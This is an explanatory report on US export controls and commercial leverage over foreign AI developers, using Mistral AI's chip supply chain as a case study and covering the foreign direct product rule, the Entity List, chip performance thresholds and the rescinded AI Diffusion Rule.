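# US leverage over foreign AI developers: export controls, capital and market access

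## What foreign AI developers need from the United States

Companies that build AI models outside the United States buy much of what they need from American firms, or from foreign firms that depend on American technology. The US government can restrict many of those purchases through export controls, which are rules on what may leave a country and who may receive it. Since 2022 it has used them mainly to limit the computing power that Chinese AI companies can obtain, though some of the rules also bind companies in friendly countries. American suppliers, shareholders and customers also have influence over foreign developers that does not depend on law. Both kinds of leverage are stronger the more a developer needs what Americans control.

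Mistral AI, a Paris company founded in 2023, is a useful test case because it markets itself as independent. It builds language models, many of them open-weight, meaning that anyone can download and run them. According to The Decoder's *Mistral's revenue grows 20x in one year*, chief executive Arthur Mensch told the Financial Times that Mistral offers models, software and computing power fully independent of US players. We can test that claim by examining what the company relies on at each stage, from chips to customers.

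### Mistral's supply chain

Training a large model means running an enormous number of multiplications on thousands of specialised chips. Answering users' questions afterwards, known as inference, takes the same kind of chip. *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), by the research organisation Epoch AI, describes these chips as the most important physical input to both. Mistral gets its chips from Nvidia, a Californian company. Mistral AI's product page, *AI Cloud*, lists three of Nvidia's latest processors, the GB200, GB300 and B300. Seven banks lent $830 million to install and run 13,800 GB300s at Mistral's data centre in Bruyères-le-Châtel, near Paris, according to Linklaters, the law firm that advised the banks.

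A French developer that wanted to stop buying from Nvidia would have to buy from another American designer or a Chinese one. Nvidia's chips supply more than 60% of the world's AI computing power, according to an Epoch AI estimate cited in *Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months* (2026), and Google and Amazon account for most of the rest. Those two design chips for their own data centres and for the customers who rent space in them. For a buyer who wants to own general-purpose AI chips, Nvidia's largest rival is arguably AMD, also Californian, though *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) puts its market share far lower than Nvidia's. Huawei, in China, supplies the fifth big family of AI chips. Nvidia's position looks stronger still among "sovereign" models, the industry's word for AI that a country or company keeps under its own control. *NVIDIA Dominates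 With 92% Share in Counterpoint Research's Sovereign AI LLM Index* (Einstein, 2026) puts its share at 92%.

Nvidia does not manufacture its chips. IAPS's *How AI Chips Are Made* divides the work into design, fabrication (etching the circuits onto silicon wafers) and packaging (joining the finished pieces into a working unit). Most of the fabrication and packaging happens at TSMC, a Taiwanese foundry, or company that makes chips to other firms' designs. TSMC took a record 72.5% of the foundry market in the second quarter of 2026, according to Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). That figure covers all foundry work and understates TSMC's share of AI chip production. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Components* credits TSMC with the vast majority of world capacity for the most advanced wafers and essentially all of the packaging that joins an AI processor to its memory. The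 memory comes from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. Mistral would still depend on TSMC if it switched from Nvidia's chips to Google's, which TSMC also makes, on orders from the American firm Broadcom.

TSMC in turn depends on its toolmakers. Most companies that supply machines to chip factories are based in the United States, Japan or the Netherlands, according to MacroPolo's *AI Chips Key Takeaways*. The Dutch company ASML had about 75% of the market for lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, around 2018; Nikon and Canon of Japan also make them. Only ASML makes the most advanced kind, which uses extreme ultraviolet light. Each of these machines costs more than $150 million and takes 18 months to build, according to MacroPolo. ASML's machines contain American parts, and two American companies, Cadence and Synopsys, lead in the software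 that engineers use to lay out chips.

A developer that cannot afford thousands of chips can rent time on them, usually from an American company. By Epoch AI's count, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. According to a separate tally by location on Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, 72% of the computing power added since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, leaving less than a fifth for all other countries.

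Mistral is trying to get out of that position by building data centres. Its 40-megawatt site at Bruyères-le-Châtel has trained models since early 2026, according to VentureBeat's *Mistral AI launches Vibe, expands into industrial AI*. The company has also announced a 10-megawatt site for inference at Les Ulis, also near Paris, and a 23-megawatt site in Sweden is due in 2027. Mistral aims for up to one gigawatt by 2030, according to its *In-region inference, open models, and new European infrastructure for sovereign AI* (2026), and the three sites total about 7% of that. To finance the rest, it has pre-sold capacity to five large European organisations, including ASML, on contracts of about five years with no early exit. Stanciuc (2026), in *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet*, points out that ASML is also a leading investor in Mistral, so its order is weaker evidence of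 demand than an outside customer's would be.

Contrary to Mensch's claim, The Decoder notes that some of Mistral's services still run on the servers of big American cloud companies. *Mistral x HUMAIN* (2026) mentions that Mistral expanded a partnership with Microsoft in the summer of 2026 to get more capacity in Europe. Even in a data centre of its own, Mistral would still depend on an American company, Nvidia, for the processors.

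Mistral depends less on the United States for money and customers than for chips. Samsung led its €3 billion funding round in 2026, and Mistral AI's *Making sovereign, open-weight AI the technology frontier* lists Nvidia and several American funds among the other investors. About 60% of Mistral's revenue comes from Europe. Its clients include Airbus, HSBC and TotalEnergies, and in January 2026 the French armed forces ministry signed a framework agreement to run its models on national infrastructure, TIME (2026) reported. Losing the American market would hurt Mistral, but losing access to new American chips would probably stop it from training competitive models, because there is no European replacement.

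Mensch's claim therefore holds up reasonably well for the models themselves and badly for the hardware underneath them.

### Export licences and the law behind them

An export licence is a government's permission to send a particular item to a particular recipient for a particular use. In the United States, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) grants licences for civilian goods and for "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. BIS also writes and enforces the Export Administration Regulations (EAR).

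The EAR sort controlled goods by classification number. Most AI chips above certain performance thresholds fall under 3A090. Whether a seller needs a licence depends on the classification number, the destination country, the recipient and the intended use. Most American goods can be exported to most places without one. When a licence is required, BIS can grant it, attach conditions or refuse. Shipping without a required licence is an offence. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 sets criminal penalties of up to $1 million per violation, and up to 20 years in prison for individuals. BIS can also bar an offender from dealing in US-controlled goods, which may be worse for a company that depends on American chips.

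France is not among the destinations for which BIS now requires a licence for advanced AI chips, going by the list in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) by the American law firm Morrison Foerster. US leverage over Mistral is therefore mostly latent, but BIS could activate it quickly by issuing an "interim final rule", which takes effect before the public comments on it. One such rule in November 2026 added licence requirements for five countries, including Brazil and Singapore, and took effect three days after its text was publicly filed.

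The EAR are extraterritorial, meaning that the United States applies them to conduct outside its own borders. They continue to apply to an item after it has left the country, whereas customs rules ordinarily do not. If Mistral sold some of its GB300s to a company in Morocco, that would be a "reexport"; if it transferred them to another company in Lyon, that would be an "in-country transfer". Either can require a US licence, depending on the recipient and the use, even though no American takes part and nothing crosses an American border. The EAR can also cover chips that have never been in the United States, such as a processor that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to France. This is because the foreign direct product rule covers goods made abroad with the help of US technology.

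*New Momentum, Old Problems*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes European sensitivity about sovereignty as a serious obstacle to further US controls on chipmaking machines, particularly if Congress mandated them and enforced them by cutting off American technology.

### Weaponized interdependence

The standard theory of why US leverage works comes from *Weaponized Interdependence*, by the political scientists Farrell and Newman (2019). They argue that many networks grow lopsided, with a few hubs that have far more connections than other nodes and are hard to avoid. A state that governs a hub can watch what passes through it (the "panopticon effect") or cut an adversary off (the "chokepoint effect"). Their argument opposes a hopeful view of globalisation, in which trade and communication scatter power too widely for any single state to do much with it.

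The article's main financial example is SWIFT, the Belgian-based system through which banks send one another payment instructions. American officials obtained SWIFT data to trace terrorist money after 2001, and in 2012 American and European pressure led SWIFT to cut off Iranian banks. The article opens with the United States leaving the Iran nuclear agreement in May 2018 and restoring penalties that applied mostly to foreign firms, some with no presence in the United States. France's finance minister protested, but the penalties still mattered because few large firms can do without the American part of the financial system.

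On this account, a state that hosts a hub can exploit it only if it has effective jurisdiction over the hub and appropriate domestic institutions. For AI chips, the United States has an institution made for the purpose in BIS. Licensing serves both effects, since a refusal acts as a chokepoint and officials learn from applications who is buying, how much and for what.

The jurisdiction condition fits AI less well. Nvidia is in California, but the foundry is in Taiwan, the best lithography machines come from the Netherlands and most of the memory comes from South Korea. Each of those governments controls a chokepoint too. The United States can control the hubs abroad only by persuading the host government or applying its own law extraterritorially, and both reduce goodwill toward it. The institutional condition can also weaken. According to CSIS, BIS has lost many experienced staff, including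 people who had negotiated earlier agreements with allies, and has cut back its contacts with foreign governments.

### Legal and commercial leverage

Legal leverage is a rule backed by penalties. Commercial leverage exists when a firm complies to avoid losing a supplier, investor or market it needs, whether or not a rule requires it to.

Nvidia's leverage over Mistral is almost purely commercial. Nvidia sells chips to Mistral and owns some of its shares. It will also have use of the Bruyères-le-Châtel data centre, according to Gide, the law firm that advised Mistral on the loan. The main components of AI chips have been in tight supply since 2023, so Nvidia has considerable influence over which customers have to wait. Mistral would have strong reasons to agree to a reasonable request from Nvidia, even if no government official were involved.

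ASML earned 27% of its revenue in China in 2025 and roughly 16% in the United States, according to CSIS, so sales alone give it more reason to please Chinese customers than American ones. US leverage over ASML comes from the American technology in its machines, and the US government can use that leverage only if it is willing to write or threaten a rule.

Commercial and legal leverage are also held by different people. Companies such as Nvidia hold the commercial kind, and they generally want to sell, so a government that wants a chip withheld must usually pass a rule. That rule turns a commercial dependence into a legal one. But legal rules aimed at foreigners also depend on commerce. American prosecutors have little hold over a foreign manager who stays outside the United States, while the US government can reliably forbid American firms to supply that manager's company. The force of that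 threat is roughly proportional to what the company would lose, so a developer that needed nothing American could largely ignore it.

### From 2022 to 2026

BIS imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips and chipmaking equipment for China in October 2022 and tightened them a year later. In January 2025, at the end of the Biden administration, it issued the AI Diffusion Rule, a licensing scheme for AI chips and some model weights that would have applied worldwide. In April, new restrictions blocked a chip that AMD had designed for China to comply with the earlier limits, which cost the company about $800 million. In May, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, and for the next eighteen months companies could not be sure which parts of it still applied. The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 formally rescinded most of the Diffusion Rule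 and added a licence requirement for chips in data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. Comments are due by 19 January 2027, according to Morrison Foerster.

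## How US law applies to goods made in other countries

BIS can require a licence only for an item that is "subject to the EAR", the regulations' term for what falls under US jurisdiction. This includes anything inside the United States, even a foreign product in transit to another country, and anything of US origin, wherever it is. Neither category covers a chip that TSMC makes in Taiwan and ships straight to Europe. But the EAR also cover a foreign-made item if it contains enough American parts or if somebody used American technology to make it.

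BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules* states that goods made with American technology can be subject to the EAR and still not need a licence.

### American parts: the de minimis rule

Under the de minimis ("too small to matter") rule, a foreign-made product stays outside the EAR if controlled American content makes up no more than a set share of its value. For most destinations the limit is 25%, according to BIS's *§ 734.4 De minimis U.S. content*. It is 10% for the countries under the heaviest US sanctions, such as Cuba, Iran and North Korea, and zero for some sensitive products.

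American content is "controlled" if shipping it by itself to the finished product's destination would require a US licence. The same product can therefore have a different percentage of controlled content for each destination. Exporters calculate this percentage themselves by dividing the value of the controlled content by the value of the finished product. They must use fair market values without depreciation, according to the calculation rules CustomsMobile reproduces as of August 2026.

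Suppose a German company assembles an ordinary office server and sells it for $20,000. The server contains $6,000 of American parts, of which $4,000 would need a licence for China. For a Chinese customer, the controlled share is 4,000 ÷ 20,000, or 20%. This is below the 25% limit, so the server is outside the EAR and the company needs no US licence. For an Iranian customer, nearly every American part would need a licence, so the share is close to 30%, above the 10% limit for Iran. Now suppose the company adds a $1,500 American component that needs a licence for China, and raises its price by the same amount. The controlled share for China becomes 5,500 ÷ 21,500, or about 25.6%, and the server comes under the EAR.

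The German company could not use this calculation for every computer. The limit is zero for powerful computers that contain certain American chips and are bound for some destinations. It is also zero for military goods with certain American components bound for countries under a US arms embargo, and for some jet-engine and encryption technology. The same limit applies to a class of lithography machines used to make advanced chips, unless the country that first exported the machine has such equipment on its own control list. An ally can therefore exempt such a sale from the zero limit by adopting its own control. Japan added equipment of this kind to its list in July 2023.

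BIS applies the zero limit most aggressively to other chipmaking machines. Suppose a company outside the United States builds a $5 million etching machine with one American-made control chip worth $50. The American share is 0.001%, far too small to matter under the ordinary rule. But BIS sets no minimum for specified chipmaking machines that contain a US-origin integrated circuit on its control list and are going to Macau or a country in group D:5, which includes China. The $50 chip therefore puts the whole machine under US law if it is going to one of those places, unless one of the rule's exclusions applies. The chip would not have this effect if the company sold the same machine to a factory in France.

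### American technology: the foreign direct product rule

The foreign direct product rule can apply to an item regardless of the value of its American parts, even if it has none. The item must meet both of the rule's two tests.

One test concerns how the item was made. An item meets this test if it is the "direct product" of specified American technology or software, meaning that it results immediately from their use. It also meets the test if it was made in a plant and either the plant or a "major component" of it is such a direct product. A major component is equipment essential to production, such as an etching machine. The other test concerns where the item is going or who is buying it.

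Almost all advanced chips meet the production test. In the January 2025 text archived as AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), the version for AI chips lists 27 classification numbers of software and technology, any one of which is enough to meet the test. Chip designers mostly use American software, and foundries depend on American machines for several steps. A law-journal note, *United States Announces Export Controls to Restrict China's Ability to Purchase*, observes that all high-end chips produced worldwide have some connection to the United States. In practice, then, whether the rule applies usually depends on the destination or buyer, and BIS has changed the rule's scope mainly by rewriting the destination and buyer criteria.

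### From Huawei to chipmaking machines

The first version of the rule dates to 1959, according to *Out of Control* (Teter, 2026), a law-journal comment on the rule's growth. For about sixty years it was a fairly obscure provision covering sensitive technology and a limited set of countries.

BIS put the Chinese company Huawei on its Entity List in 2019, which cut it off from American goods. TSMC could still make Huawei's own chip designs in Taiwan, because the finished chips were foreign-made and their American content did not exceed the de minimis limit. In May 2020 BIS therefore wrote a version of the foreign direct product rule aimed at Huawei and its listed affiliates, and in August it extended the rule to sales in which any of them was a buyer or intermediary. TSMC stopped supplying Huawei that September. *Understanding the Foreign Direct Product Rule* points out that the rule was new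 in targeting a specific entity.

BIS then applied the method to whole countries. It announced versions for Russia and Belarus on 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine. In October 2022 it issued the advanced computing version, which covers advanced AI chips and computers containing them. A companion version covers a group of Chinese organisations that BIS associates with supercomputing and military work.

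The December 2024 additions cover machines that make chips. BIS's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) created one version of the foreign direct product rule for specified machines going to Macau or group D:5, and another for equipment going to particular listed companies. A machine can fall under these versions because it contains a Taiwanese chip, if the factory that made the chip relies on covered American technology. BIS exempted machines exported from Japan, the Netherlands and about thirty other countries, and some members of Congress have sought to narrow this exemption through the MATCH Act. Even specialists find the provisions difficult, and *Summary of BIS's December 5, 2024, Chip Controls*, a law firm's guide, calls them a "mess".

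The versions that matter most for AI differ as follows.

| Version | Goods covered | Destination or buyer |
|---|---|---|
| Entity List footnote 1 (2020) | Items made with specified US technology or equipment | Huawei and its listed affiliates |
| Entity List footnote 4 (2022) | Any item made with specified US technology or equipment | Listed organisations tied to supercomputing |
| Advanced computing, § 734.9(h) (2022) | Advanced AI chips and computers containing them | China at first; any country since January 2025 |
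| Chipmaking equipment (2024) | Specified chipmaking machines | Macau and group D:5 |
| Entity List footnote 5 (2024) | Other chipmaking equipment on the BIS control list | Listed companies tied to advanced chipmaking |

### A chip made in Taiwan and sold in France

The advanced computing version has the widest geographical scope. Its destination test originally covered China. In October 2023 BIS added other countries, as well as companies headquartered in China, wherever they operate. In January 2025 the AI Diffusion Rule changed the destination to "any location worldwide", so every shipment meets the test. The November 2026 rule ended the Diffusion Rule but kept the worldwide scope of § 734.9(h). Morrison Foerster calls this "a major development".

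The same rule removed the Diffusion Rule's worldwide licence requirement, according to BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026). The US therefore has jurisdiction over advanced AI chips worldwide but requires a licence only for certain countries, companies and uses.

If TSMC made one of Mistral's Nvidia processors in Taiwan and the chip never entered the United States, it is still subject to the EAR when it arrives at Bruyères-le-Châtel. Its performance puts it in the controlled class. It meets the production test in several ways, because Nvidia supplied the design, which engineers prepared with American software, and TSMC's factory contains American machines. It meets the destination test automatically. The sale needs no licence, however, because Mistral is a French company in a country for which BIS requires none.

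Mistral would need a US licence to sell the chip later to the Paris subsidiary of a Chinese company, because the sale would be an in-country transfer. BIS confirmed this requirement on 31 May 2026. According to *BIS Confirms Advanced Chip License Requirements Extend to D:5 and Macau-Headquartered Entities* (2026), companies had become unsure whether it still applied after BIS stopped enforcing the Diffusion Rule.

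Worldwide scope also makes new restrictions easier to write. BIS can require a licence for Brazil simply by adding the country to a list, as it did in November, without first deciding whether a Taiwanese-made chip there is under its jurisdiction.

The Diffusion Rule also contained a version for AI models. It treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a "plant" and the trained weights as the plant's product. A sufficiently large model trained in France on Nvidia chips could therefore have come under American export law, even if every engineer who worked on it was French. Models with published weights were exempt, so the open-weight part of Mistral's business would not have been covered. Under the text in AGORA, fine-tuning a covered model or quantizing it (storing the weights at lower precision) would not have changed its status. In November 2026 BIS deleted the classification for model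 weights on which this version depended, but a future administration could still use the same legal idea.

### The Entity List and the affiliates rule

Most of the rules so far depend on where an item is going. The Entity List adds restrictions based on who is buying it. A seller needs a licence to supply a listed company with the items named in its entry, often everything subject to the EAR, and BIS commonly reviews such applications with a presumption of denial. Officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, and sometimes the Treasury, can add a company by majority vote but must agree unanimously to remove one.

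The Export Control Reform Act provides a broad legal basis. It authorises a list of foreign persons the government considers a threat to national security and foreign policy, and lets BIS restrict their access to controlled items without first asking for public comment (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

An ordinary listing does not bring more goods under American jurisdiction. The German server with 20% controlled content stays outside the EAR even if its Chinese buyer is on the list, because the buyer's status does not affect which parts count. For selected companies, the footnotes in the table extend jurisdiction to more goods. If the buyer has a footnote 4 designation, for instance, a product made abroad with covered American technology can need a licence regardless of its American content. According to a BIS summary table, the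 footnote 4 rule also applies when the listed company never handles the product, as long as the seller knows it will be used to produce or develop something that company has ordered.

Until September 2025 the list applied mainly to the companies it named. Exporters could often lawfully supply a listed company's separate subsidiary, although they were supposed to treat the connection as a warning sign. The affiliates rule, which BIS issued that month, extended the restrictions to any foreign company owned 50% or more, directly or indirectly, by listed entities. Stakes are added together, so a firm is covered if one listed company owns 30% of it and another owns 20%. For about six weeks the rule covered Nexperia, a Dutch chipmaker with a listed Chinese parent.

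BIS suspended the affiliates rule for one year on 10 November 2025, during a trade truce with China. On 9 November 2026 it extended the suspension to 10 January 2027, and the rule will return then unless BIS acts again. On the day of the extension, China's commerce ministry prolonged the suspension of its own export controls on 16 American entities by two months, describing this as part of carrying out what the two governments had agreed in trade talks, according to Xinhua's *China extends suspension of export controls on 16 U.S. entities* (2026). BIS wrote the affiliates rule to stop evasion, but it has become something to trade in negotiations, and a European company with a Chinese shareholder can't plan much beyond the next deadline.

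Suspending the affiliates rule makes less difference for advanced AI chips, because Chinese-headquartered groups and their subsidiaries need a licence for these chips whether or not anyone in the group is on the Entity List. The rule matters more for the other things a developer or chipmaker buys, and for firms in which owners on the Entity List hold half the shares without being the ultimate parent.

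### Why foreign firms obey

The most visible penalties are fines and prison sentences. BIS can impose a civil fine of up to twice the value of the transaction without proving that the company intended to break the law. In 2023 Seagate, a hard-drive maker run from California, agreed to pay $300 million after BIS accused it of selling Huawei more than seven million foreign-made drives in breach of the 2020 rule. Seagate's two main competitors had stopped selling to Huawei when the rule changed, so Seagate could not easily argue that the rule was unclear.

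Seagate had American offices and assets, which made it easy to punish. A company without them has more to fear from losing American supplies. In April 2018 BIS banned the Chinese telecoms manufacturer ZTE from receiving American goods for seven years, after finding that it had made false statements while settling an earlier case about sales to Iran and North Korea. Within a month ZTE announced that it had stopped its major operating activities. BIS lifted the ban in July, after ZTE had paid $1 billion and placed another $400 million in escrow.

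TSMC is far stronger than ZTE was, but it needs American machines, spare parts and service engineers to keep its factories running, and many of its largest customers are American. No Chinese order would be worth risking those supplies and customers. Executives also face the threat of prosecution themselves, and one who is safe at home may be arrested on a business trip. Canadian police arrested Huawei's finance chief, Meng Wanzhou, at Vancouver airport in December 2018 at the request of the United States, and she could not return to China for almost three years. The charges concerned bank fraud and Iran sanctions, but the arrest showed executives elsewhere that they too could be detained while travelling.

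BIS widened the range of threats in November 2026, warning that foreign persons involved in evading the new rule could face Entity List designation or temporary export prohibitions. It said countries that tolerate evasion could face import restrictions, new licence requirements for chips or a lower standing in the US export control system.

The penalties also affect a foreign developer that tries to avoid American chips. In May 2025 BIS warned companies that using Chinese advanced chips, including specific models of Huawei's Ascend, risked violating US export controls. *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips* lists imprisonment, fines and loss of export privileges among the possible consequences. The warning rests on the theory that the chips were probably made with American technology and without the required licence, so anyone who knowingly uses them is dealing in illegally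 supplied goods. On that theory, a French developer could break American law by buying a Chinese chip from a Chinese company. BIS would probably hesitate to bring such a case against a firm in an allied country, but a company that also buys from Nvidia has little reason to take the risk.

### Is American technology enough for jurisdiction?

Many foreign governments and lawyers think the United States has no right to make some of these rules. *A Primer on Extraterritoriality* explains that international law distinguishes the power to make law from the powers to judge conduct in court and to compel obedience. The dispute is about the power to make law. A state may regulate conduct, even abroad, if it has a "genuine connection" to it, as *New Global Corporate Regulatory Power* puts it. The usual connections are that the conduct happens on the state's territory or has substantial effects there,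 that the person acting is its national, or that the conduct threatens its essential security.

When a Taiwanese foundry sells a chip to a Chinese company, the sale takes place abroad and neither party is American. The only link to the United States is that American technology was used to make the chip. Critics say this link is not enough, because a product does not take on the nationality of the tools used to make it. If it did, Germany could regulate any product made on a German lathe. *How to Criticize U.S. Extraterritorial Jurisdiction (Part II)* concludes that applying foreign direct product rules to foreign companies abroad appears to violate customary international law. The post also faults China's foreign ministry for choosing weak examples of American overreach, so its conclusion is hard to attribute to hostility to US policy. *Limits on the Extraterritoriality* (Voetelink 2022)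 describes the United States as the state "most proactive" in this kind of jurisdiction.

European governments made much the same objection in 1982. The Reagan administration tried to stop European firms from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline, partly on the ground that the firms used American technology under licence. The European Community replied that goods and technology have no nationality in international law. France and Britain ordered companies to honour their contracts, and Reagan withdrew the measures in November. The episode suggests that allied governments can make the United States retreat if they act together and are willing to order their own companies to disregard US controls, though it did not settle the law.

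The American reply rests mostly on security. BIS argued in the December 2024 rule that China's leaders see chips as central to military modernisation, and that advanced chips could improve weapons design and surveillance. This argument appeals to the protective principle in international law, which lets a state regulate foreign conduct that endangers its essential interests. BIS also noted that many of the chips concerned originated in the United States or were made with American technology. Defenders can add that foundries choose to buy American machines, and that a buyer who knows the conditions attached to them has little ground for complaint later.

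The disagreement is over how broadly the protective principle applies. Its standard examples are offences that directly harm a state, such as counterfeiting its currency or spying on it. The rules cover an AI chip whether it ends up in a weapons laboratory or a shopping app. If possible military use is enough, a state could claim jurisdiction over most of modern industry. But the principle would be of little use if a government had to trace a particular chip to a particular weapon before acting. The American case looks reasonably good for an Nvidia processor, which an American company designed and sells, but poor for the etching machine with the $50 chip, where the American contribution is trivial and seems to serve mainly as a pretext for jurisdiction.

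Courts are unlikely to settle the matter soon. *Out of Control* finds growing tension between the rule and both international and American law, but concludes that companies are unlikely to sue and win. Congress has exempted most export control decisions from ordinary judicial review, so a company would have to argue that BIS exceeded its authority altogether. It would also be suing the agency that decides its licence applications.

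Even if the United States clearly lost the legal argument, less might change than the critics hope. It would still have full authority over companies on its own territory, and customary international law does not require it to let them sell to a foreign firm that has ignored its export rules.

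## Licences for AI chips

Computing power is the licensing criterion specific to AI chips. If a chip's computing power is above the limits, whether a sale needs a licence depends on the destination, the buyer's ownership and the intended use.

### How BIS measures a chip

BIS rates a chip by its total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak speed in trillions of multiply-accumulate operations per second. Each operation multiplies two numbers and adds the result to a running total, which is most of the computation in running a neural network. The formula includes a factor of two because manufacturers count the multiplication and the addition separately. The speed on the data sheet already includes this factor, so it only has to be multiplied by the bit length, the number of binary digits in each number the chip multiplies.

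TPP takes bit length into account because chips work faster on shorter numbers. A chip that handles 8-bit numbers twice as fast as 16-bit numbers has the same TPP at both lengths. If the results differ, BIS uses the highest. It ignores the higher speeds Nvidia advertises for "sparse" calculations, in which the chip skips some of the zeros.

The GB300, the processor in Mistral's data centre at Bruyères-le-Châtel, can perform 15,000 trillion operations per second on 4-bit numbers. That is 7,500 MacTOPS, so its TPP is 2 × 7,500 × 4 = 60,000. Nvidia designed the H20 for Chinese customers under the 2023 limits. It reaches 148 MacTOPS on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is 2 × 148 × 8 = 2,368, or about 4% of the GB300's.

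| Chip | Peak speed (trillion operations per second) | Bit length | TPP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia GB300 | 15,000 | 4 | 60,000 |
| AMD MI325X | 2,615 | 8 | about 20,900 |
| Nvidia H200 | 1,979 | 8 | 15,832 |
| Nvidia H20 | 296 | 8 | 2,368 |

A chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more falls into the strictest class, 3A090.a. So does a data-centre chip with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a "performance density" (TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres) of at least 5.92. BIS added the density test in October 2023 to stop buyers from building powerful systems out of many small, efficient chips.

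A second class, 3A090.b, covers somewhat weaker data-centre chips. It includes chips with a TPP between 2,400 and 4,800 and a density of at least 1.6, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 3.2. The H20 narrowly fails both tests. Its TPP of 2,368 is too low for the first, and its density of 2.9, based on an area of about 814 square millimetres, is too low for the second.

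Nvidia could design a chip so close to the limits because BIS publishes them. It had done the same with the first controls, in October 2022, which applied only to chips that could also exchange data quickly with other chips. Nvidia slowed that exchange and sold the modified chips in China as the A800 and H800 until BIS dropped the speed condition a year later.

TPP also leaves out memory speed, which matters a great deal for inference. The H20 reads about 4,000 gigabytes per second from its memory, faster than the H100, which has far more computing power. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would now need a licence to sell the H20 to China, and the company took a charge of about $4.5 billion on unsold stock and purchase commitments. The administration changed its policy again that summer.

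### Destination, headquarters and end use

The destination is one of three things that can each trigger the licence requirement for a chip above the thresholds. BIS requires a licence to send such a chip to a country in group D:1 (national security concerns), D:4 (missile technology concerns) or D:5 (arms embargoes). Many countries are in more than one group, and most Gulf states are in D:4.

A company buying chips anywhere in the world also needs a licence if it or its ultimate parent has its headquarters in Macau or a D:5 country.

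The third trigger is end use. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are for certain military purposes or, since November, for a data centre that rents large amounts of computing power to Chinese companies. The EAR's definition of "knowledge" includes awareness that something is highly probable, so a seller can't avoid the requirement by not asking what the chips are for.

When a seller applies, BIS sends the application to the Defense, State and Energy departments, which normally have 30 days to make a recommendation. If the agencies disagree, the case can go up through a series of committees, in principle as far as the President. The regulations also set the standard of review. Under a presumption of approval, officials need a reason to refuse. Under a presumption of denial, the applicant needs a strong reason for an exception, so most don't apply. Case-by-case review has no default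 answer, so officials have the most discretion and companies find it hardest to plan.

When BIS moved some sales to China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it estimated in the Federal Register (2026) that the change would bring in 100 more applications a year.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

Before 2025, most countries outside the D groups could buy AI chips without a licence. The Biden administration worried that China was getting chips through some of these countries, and that large AI data centres would move to places where the United States had little control over security. In response, it published the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025 as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The rule required a licence for every destination but relaxed the requirement according to a country's standing with Washington.

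The top tier consisted of the United States and 18 partners, including France, Germany, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. Companies based in these countries could buy chips for use there under a licence exception, which allows shipments without an application if the parties meet its conditions. According to the law firm Hogan Lovells, buyers in certain transactions had to certify that they would not transfer the chips outside the top tier, even by renting out access to them. If an order exceeded 253 million TPP, BIS had to receive the certificate before the first shipment. Mistral's 13,800 GB300s total 828 million TPP, which is above that threshold.

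The bottom tier was Macau and group D:5, for which BIS kept the presumption of denial.

Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Poland, Singapore and Switzerland, was in the middle tier. Each country had a cap of 790 million TPP for 2025 to 2027. That equals about 50,000 H100s, the standard AI chip when BIS drafted the rule, or about 13,200 GB300s. The rule would therefore have allowed each country less computing power over three years than Mistral has installed at one site.

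There were several ways around the cap:

- Small orders did not count. *BIS Announces New Regulatory Framework for AI*, a law firm's guide, puts the limit at 26.9 million TPP per recipient per year, which is about 1,700 H100s.
- A company could become a "national validated end user" by meeting security requirements. It then got its own allocation for each country, rising to about 5 billion TPP by the end of 2027. BIS explained that this allocation no longer counted against the country's.
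- Companies from the top tier could become "universal validated end users" and build almost anywhere, provided they kept at least 75% of their AI computing power in the top tier and put no more than 7% in any one country outside it. American companies also had to keep half of theirs at home.

The last of these favoured Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which already had most of their data centres in top-tier countries. A cloud company from India or Brazil could apply only for the national status.

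The rule also created classification 4E091 for the unpublished weights of the most advanced models, those trained with more than 10^26 operations. This threshold was meant to rise as open-weight models improved. BIS reasoned that anyone who copied the weights would get the benefit of the computing power used to train them without needing the chips. Sending covered weights abroad would have required a licence, with an exception for companies based in top-tier countries.

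Chip companies objected that the rule was far too broad. The Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, told BIS that the rule imposed licensing and quotas on "a vast array of mainstream computing products", regardless of their use or how few a buyer had. SIA (2025) also called the rule poorly calibrated and uninformed by accurate data. The association's members stood to lose sales, so one might discount the complaint somewhat, but foreign governments objected too. The rule put 17 of the European Union's 27 members in the middle tier. The European Commission protested on the day the White House announced it, arguing that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States and not a security risk. The division also fitted badly with the EU's single market, in which a company in Germany can ordinarily ship goods to Poland without seeking permission.

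A defender might say the rule is better than its reputation, because requiring licences for a few suspect countries mostly moves the diversion to neighbouring countries. Worldwide caps would have been harder to evade. They would also have given large buyers a reason to accept security conditions in return for more chips. But the burden fell on many countries that had done nothing wrong, and a government with a low cap had an obvious reason to consider Huawei's chips.

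Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI*. Two days earlier, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule, saying in part that it would have damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The formal rescission came on 19 November 2026 and also ended classification 4E091. Morrison Foerster notes that BIS kept one of the rule's licence exceptions, for companies that develop and manufacture chips.

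### The law since November 2026

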